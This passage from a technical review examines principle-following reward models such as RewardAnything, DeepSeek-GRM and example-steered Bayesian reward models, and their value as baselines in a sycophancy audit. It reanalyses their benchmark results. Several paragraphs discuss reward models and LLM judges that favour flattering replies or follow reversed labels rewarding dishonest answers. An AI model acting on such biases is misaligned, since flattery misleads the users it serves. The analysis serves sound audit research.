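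Training used reinforcement learning. The model wrote 20 evaluations of each list, and the algorithm made the evaluations with above-average rewards more probable. The reward had two parts:

reward = 0.15 × format + 0.85 × accuracy

The format part covers whether the evaluation contains reasoning, has a readable structure, scores the replies, and gives a ranking that matches those scores. The accuracy part measures agreement with the reference and penalizes serious errors more than small ones. If three replies have reference scores of 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two is worse than swapping the last two, because the first two differ by three points and the last two by one. The model also gets partial credit for scores close to the reference, for using the scale in a similar way, and for getting the overall order and the top replies right.

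The training method strongly affected accuracy. On RABench, the team's test of how well models follow new principles, the finished model ranked 81.9 percent of pairs correctly. A version trained to imitate the reference evaluations reached only 62.3 percent, below the 71.3 percent of Qwen3-8B without extra training. With its written reasoning switched off, the finished model's accuracy fell to 73.9 percent.

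### Testing obedience to new principles

RABench uses the 50 principles that the team kept out of training. Ten language models answered prompts from RewardBench while trying to follow each principle, and the reward models being tested rank these answers. The benchmark contains 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (ordinary reward model) | 63.0% |
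| FsfairX-LLaMA3 (ordinary reward model) | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| RewardAnything-8B | 81.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |

RewardAnything did about as well as GPT-4.1 and much better than the ordinary reward models. However, a version trained and tested without principles still scored 67.4 percent. The replies came from models of very different ability, and the stronger models probably wrote better replies under most principles. A score of 70 percent is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the principles. The reversal pairs of Pitis and colleagues are a stricter test, because a model that doesn't use the criterion gets only about half of them right.

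Part of the improvement over Qwen3-8B may also come from formatting. *RewardAnything* reports a second measure, Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. For GPT-4.1 the two measures agree, since its accuracy of 82.5 percent implies the reported τ of 0.65. Qwen3-8B's τ of 0.53 implies an accuracy of about 76.5 percent, but its reported accuracy is 71.3 percent. The most likely explanation is that some of its evaluations were incomplete or unreadable and lowered only the accuracy figure. If so, nearly half of the ten-point improvement came from producing usable rankings more reliably.

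#### Where the right answers came from

The reference rankings came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The algorithm looked for the longest sequence of replies in one judge's ranking whose order enough judges supported (for example, three of the four). A tie counted as support. The final scores came from the judge whose ranking contained that sequence.

Two people then decided whether each ranking was valid, and the team kept only those that both accepted. They agreed 89 percent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57. For two people, the formula for kappa is

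κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These two figures imply a chance agreement of about 74 percent, the level expected if each person accepted about 85 percent of the rankings. The check therefore removed some errors, but it was weaker than 89 percent suggests. Approving a plausible ranking is also easier than producing one, so the annotators may have accepted rankings they would not have chosen themselves.

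A bias that all four judges share could pass this check and end up in the labels treated as correct. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges chose flattering replies far more often than people did, so this is a realistic concern for a sycophancy audit. The problem also affects the comparison in the table, because GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 helped make the labels and RewardAnything learned from labels by the same four judges, advantages that the ordinary reward models did not have.

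*RLBFF* (2025) introduced PrincipleBench, a smaller benchmark labeled by people. Three annotators judged whether replies had faults such as repetition, missing information or awkward phrasing. The benchmark keeps only the labels all three agreed on, which makes its 487 samples more trustworthy. But hardly anyone wants a repetitive reply, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model will follow a principle that goes against its usual preferences.

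### Whether one clear principle removes a bias

*RewardAnything* makes the stronger claim that, on RM-Bench, a clear principle can largely eliminate the biases that ordinary reward models pick up from preference data. RM-Bench, a standard benchmark for reward models, varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. The correct answer is more detailed and better formatted in the easy comparisons, while the incorrect answer is in the hard ones. A model that ignores style should do equally well on both.

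| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.3% | 52.6% | 36.7 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 87.4% | 52.8% | 34.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.7% | 69.5% | 16.2 |
| RewardAnything-8B | 89.4% | 84.4% | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.4% | 74.4% | 2.0 |

RewardAnything dropped only 5 points, but Qwen3-8B dropped even less without any training on principles. The training made RewardAnything more accurate on both kinds of comparison, but it does not seem to be what reduced the model's dependence on style. GPT-4.1 received the same principle and still lost 16 points, so a clear principle does not remove the bias from every model. The ordinary reward models may not have had a fair test, because the team took some scores from earlier publications that had not used this principle.

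The principle also gave the model the benchmark's labeling rule by ranking factual correctness above length and presentation. The result is therefore not evidence that a principle would remove a bias nobody had thought to mention.

The team varied the principle's wording on the hard comparisons. Accuracy was 82.5 percent with a principle based only on correctness, 81.6 percent with one that also allowed length to break ties, and noticeably lower with one that gave length and correctness equal weight. Listing accuracy and detail as goals without ranking them could be worse than saying only that good responses are preferred. A principle-following model therefore still needs an explicit order of priority, as did the judges that Ghate and colleagues tested.

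Later results on the same benchmark raise a more basic doubt about the value of the training. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 86.9 percent on RM-Bench without special training or a list of criteria. RewardAnything scored 86.4 percent overall, while its developers measured only 75.0 percent for Qwen3-8B. The two groups used different prompts and procedures, so their scores are not directly comparable. But the 11.9-point gap between their Qwen3-8B scores is as large as the improvement attributed to training, so an auditor might get much of that improvement by prompting the original model more carefully.

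### Principles that the model writes itself

A fixed principle may fit some prompts badly. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the reward model write new principles for each prompt. Their model, DeepSeek-GRM, reads the prompt and the replies, lists relevant principles, critiques each reply against them, and scores it from 1 to 10.

In an early experiment, writing its own principles did not improve GPT-4o's accuracy on a difficult set of conversations, which went from 76.1 to 75.9 percent. Accuracy rose to 77.8 percent when the researchers kept only principles that had led to correct scores. They used the right answers to select those principles, so the result shows that good principles can help but not that a model can find them on its own.

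Liu and colleagues therefore trained the model to write better principles. It first learned to imitate successful evaluations, then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for giving the best reply the highest score and −1 otherwise. Across four sets of benchmark results, the 27-billion-parameter version averaged 69.9 percent, compared with 67.5 percent when it wrote no principles and 68.6 percent for a scalar reward model trained on compatible data.

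Repeated sampling helped more. When the model wrote 32 evaluations with different principles and the researchers added up the scores, the average rose to 71.0 percent. Using a second reward model to discard the weaker evaluations raised it to 72.8 percent. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) takes a related approach but merges the principles from several evaluations into one list, combining those that mean the same thing.

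DeepSeek-GRM was weakest on questions with verifiable answers, the kind that matter most in an audit for truthfulness. It scored 59.8 percent on them, while the scalar model scored 66.7 percent. Its accuracy rose to 91.6 percent when the researchers supplied the correct answer. The model could apply the standard of correctness but often could not identify the correct answer on its own.

Self-written principles also let the model choose its own standard. If the model tends to reward flattery, it may write a principle about being supportive and then apply that principle faithfully. These principles could still help an auditor see which values a model brings to a prompt, if the auditor checks whether those values affect the scores.

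### Steering with examples

Some standards are easier to show with examples than to describe. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) give a reward model several pairs of replies with the preferred reply marked, and train it to score new replies by the standard those pairs illustrate.

The model returns two numbers for each reply, a utility u and a confidence value s. The difference in utility gives the probability that reply A is preferred to reply B, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and the confidence values determine how certain the model is about that probability:

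μ = σ(u(A) − u(B))

τ = softplus(s(A)) + softplus(s(B)) + 1

Softplus turns any number into a positive one. Together, μ and τ define a Beta distribution, a bell-shaped or flat curve over probabilities between 0 and 1, with its mean at μ. A larger τ makes the curve narrower. During training, a penalty pulls this curve towards a flat one, which represents having no idea which reply is better. The penalty weakens as the number of examples N grows. Hong and colleagues prove that, for a single training pair, the best value of μ is

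μ* = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0.1, the best probability is about 0.917 with one example and 0.994 with 16. The corresponding margins are 2.4 and 5.1. More examples therefore encourage wider margins even if they all express the same preference. An auditor should use the same number of examples in every condition, or the instruction gap will partly measure how many there were.

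The trained model followed its examples even when the labels were reversed to favour harmful or dishonest replies, reaching 89 percent accuracy under the reversed standard. The reward models in *Using Context Is Not Enough* had mostly made the same predictions after such a reversal. Hong and colleagues also reversed only some of the labels and tested the model on moral dilemmas. With 64 examples, the share of choices that followed the reversed preference differed from the share of reversed labels by an average of 7.6 percentage points. In an ablation on safety data with 32 examples, removing the penalty increased this kind of error from 0.10 to 0.25.

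Following examples did not make the model much more accurate than an ordinary reward model on RM-Bench. It scored 60.5 percent with one example and 70.8 percent with 64, while the ordinary model scored 70.2 percent with none. Examples also leave the intended standard ambiguous. If the truthful replies in the examples happen to be shorter, the model may learn to prefer short replies, whereas a written request for truth at least specifies the intended quality.

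### Rubrics learned from human choices

Xie and colleagues work in the opposite direction, turning examples into written criteria. For each pair of replies, a language model proposes a criterion that explains why people preferred one of them. A judge then applies the criterion to the pair. If the judge picks the wrong reply, the language model revises the criterion and tries again, up to ten times.

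Many of the resulting criteria overlap, so an algorithm selects a varied subset. It represents each criterion as a vector and repeatedly adds the criterion that most widens the range of meanings in the set, until new ones add almost nothing. After 70 pairs, about 60 criteria remained, which the researchers grouped under five headings.

With these criteria, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 74.4 to 80.9 percent, higher than the 78.2 percent of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which was trained on about 26 million preference pairs. However, a Llama version of the Skywork model reached 86.5 percent, so the criteria did not make large preference datasets unnecessary. The criteria also helped a stronger judge much less, raising Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy only from 86.7 to 86.9 percent.

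Learned criteria are limited as a baseline because they can reproduce biases in the preferences they are learned from. If people preferred flattering replies in the 70 pairs, a criterion that rewards flattery would explain their choices and pass the test. Unlike with a neural reward model, an auditor can read the criteria and delete that one. Gaebler and colleagues' constitution-derived reward offers similar control through its weights.

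*AdaPRA* (October 2026) extends written rubrics to AI agents that carry out long data-science tasks. Its reward model evaluates the agent's steps and output files, and can revise the rubric it is given. This may help when the first rubric for a long task turns out to be incomplete. But an audit needs a fixed standard, so the auditor would have to turn the revisions off or record them.

### Assistants trained on the scores

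Sun and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that principles affect an assistant, because they changed the principles and kept the reward model the same. They trained three versions of LLaMA-2-70b for 20 to 50 steps, under principles about helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, and tested each with multiple-choice questions.

| Principles during training | Helpful | Harmless | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
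| None (original model) | 90% | 91% | 77% |
| Helpfulness | 92% | 88% | 77% |
| Harmlessness | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| Honesty | 92% | 91% | 80% |

Each set of principles gave the best or joint best result on its own subject, though the improvements over the original model were only two or three points. Harmlessness principles also made the assistant less helpful, so a principle can worsen behavior outside its subject.

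Their main assistant, Dromedary-2, was trained for longer. Its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 89 to 98 percent, and its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, rose from 6.9 to 7.4 out of 10. The training reward also included bonuses for length and for multilingual replies, so the principles were not the only cause. Sun and colleagues report that the assistant still sometimes invented facts, and suggest that the limits of the reward model may be the cause.

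RewardAnything trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 safety prompts, using a principle that called for refusing harmful requests gently, offering alternatives, and not refusing safe requests. The trained model refused slightly fewer safe requests than the original and gave more constructive refusals. It also did better than a model trained the same way with a Skywork reward model, but this comparison changed both the reward model and the principle, so it does not isolate the principle's effect. GPT-4.1 judged the general quality of the replies, and it was also one of the four judges whose preferences the RewardAnything reward model had learned.

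Xie and colleagues used their criteria to choose between pairs of replies and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the choices. On Arena-Hard, which compares an assistant's replies with those of a reference model, the trained model won 54.2 percent of the time. Adjusting for length and formatting raised its win rate to 57.0 percent but lowered that of an assistant trained with Skywork scores from 55.1 to 50.3 percent. This suggests that the written criteria rewarded style less than Skywork did. But the researchers took the Skywork results from another publication, so differences in procedure may have contributed.

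In mathematics, Hong and colleagues trained a small model on scores from their example-based reward model, which had seen eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. The small model then solved 53.8 percent of test problems, compared with 50.4 percent after training with an exact answer checker and 51.4 percent with an ordinary reward model. Raising λ, a setting of the method, from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the result to 50.2 percent and removed the advantage.

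Liu and colleagues left such training to future work, partly because a model that writes principles and criticisms is much slower than one that returns a number. None of these projects ran the experiment missing from the Claude 2 study, which would be to train assistants with and without a request for truth and compare their sycophancy.

### When the baseline is another model

The Claude 2 baseline used the same weights as the model under audit, so any difference in scores had to come from the added text. RewardAnything has different weights, and its scores can differ from those of the audited model for many other reasons. Let m be the margin from the audited model, and m_P the margin from a principle-following model whose scores use the same scale. The difference between the instructed and ordinary margins is then

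m_P(c, x) − m(x) = [m(c, x) − m(x)] + [m_P(c, x) − m(c, x)]

The first bracket is the audited model's instruction gap. The second is the disagreement between the two models when both receive the same instruction.

Suppose the audited model gives a truthful reply a margin of −1, and a request for accuracy raises it only to −0.7. A principle-following model gives the same reply a margin of +1.5 under that request. The total difference is 2.5, of which the request's effect on the audited model accounts for 0.3. The remaining 2.2 could arise because the second model follows the request more closely, has learned more about the subject, or has learned to reward some other feature of the truthful reply.

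For self-praise, the total change in accuracy is misleading because it combines two opposing effects. Accuracy was 56.3 percent for the ordinary reward model and 89.8 percent for the instructable model with the extra rule, a difference of 33.5 points. Without that rule, the instructable model scored only 17.3 percent. The change of model, together with the helpfulness principles, therefore lowered accuracy by 39 points, and the extra rule raised it by 72.5.

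A separate reward model built on a different language model may not share the inherited value biases that Christian and colleagues found. But when the two reward models disagree, the auditor needs human labels or known answers to decide which is wrong.

An auditor could stay closer to the audited model by fine-tuning that model itself to follow principles, as Pitis and colleagues did with Mistral RM. However, the extra training also changes how the model scores replies when it receives no principle. The auditor should therefore have the fine-tuned model score the same replies without a principle, and count any change from the original scores as an effect of training.
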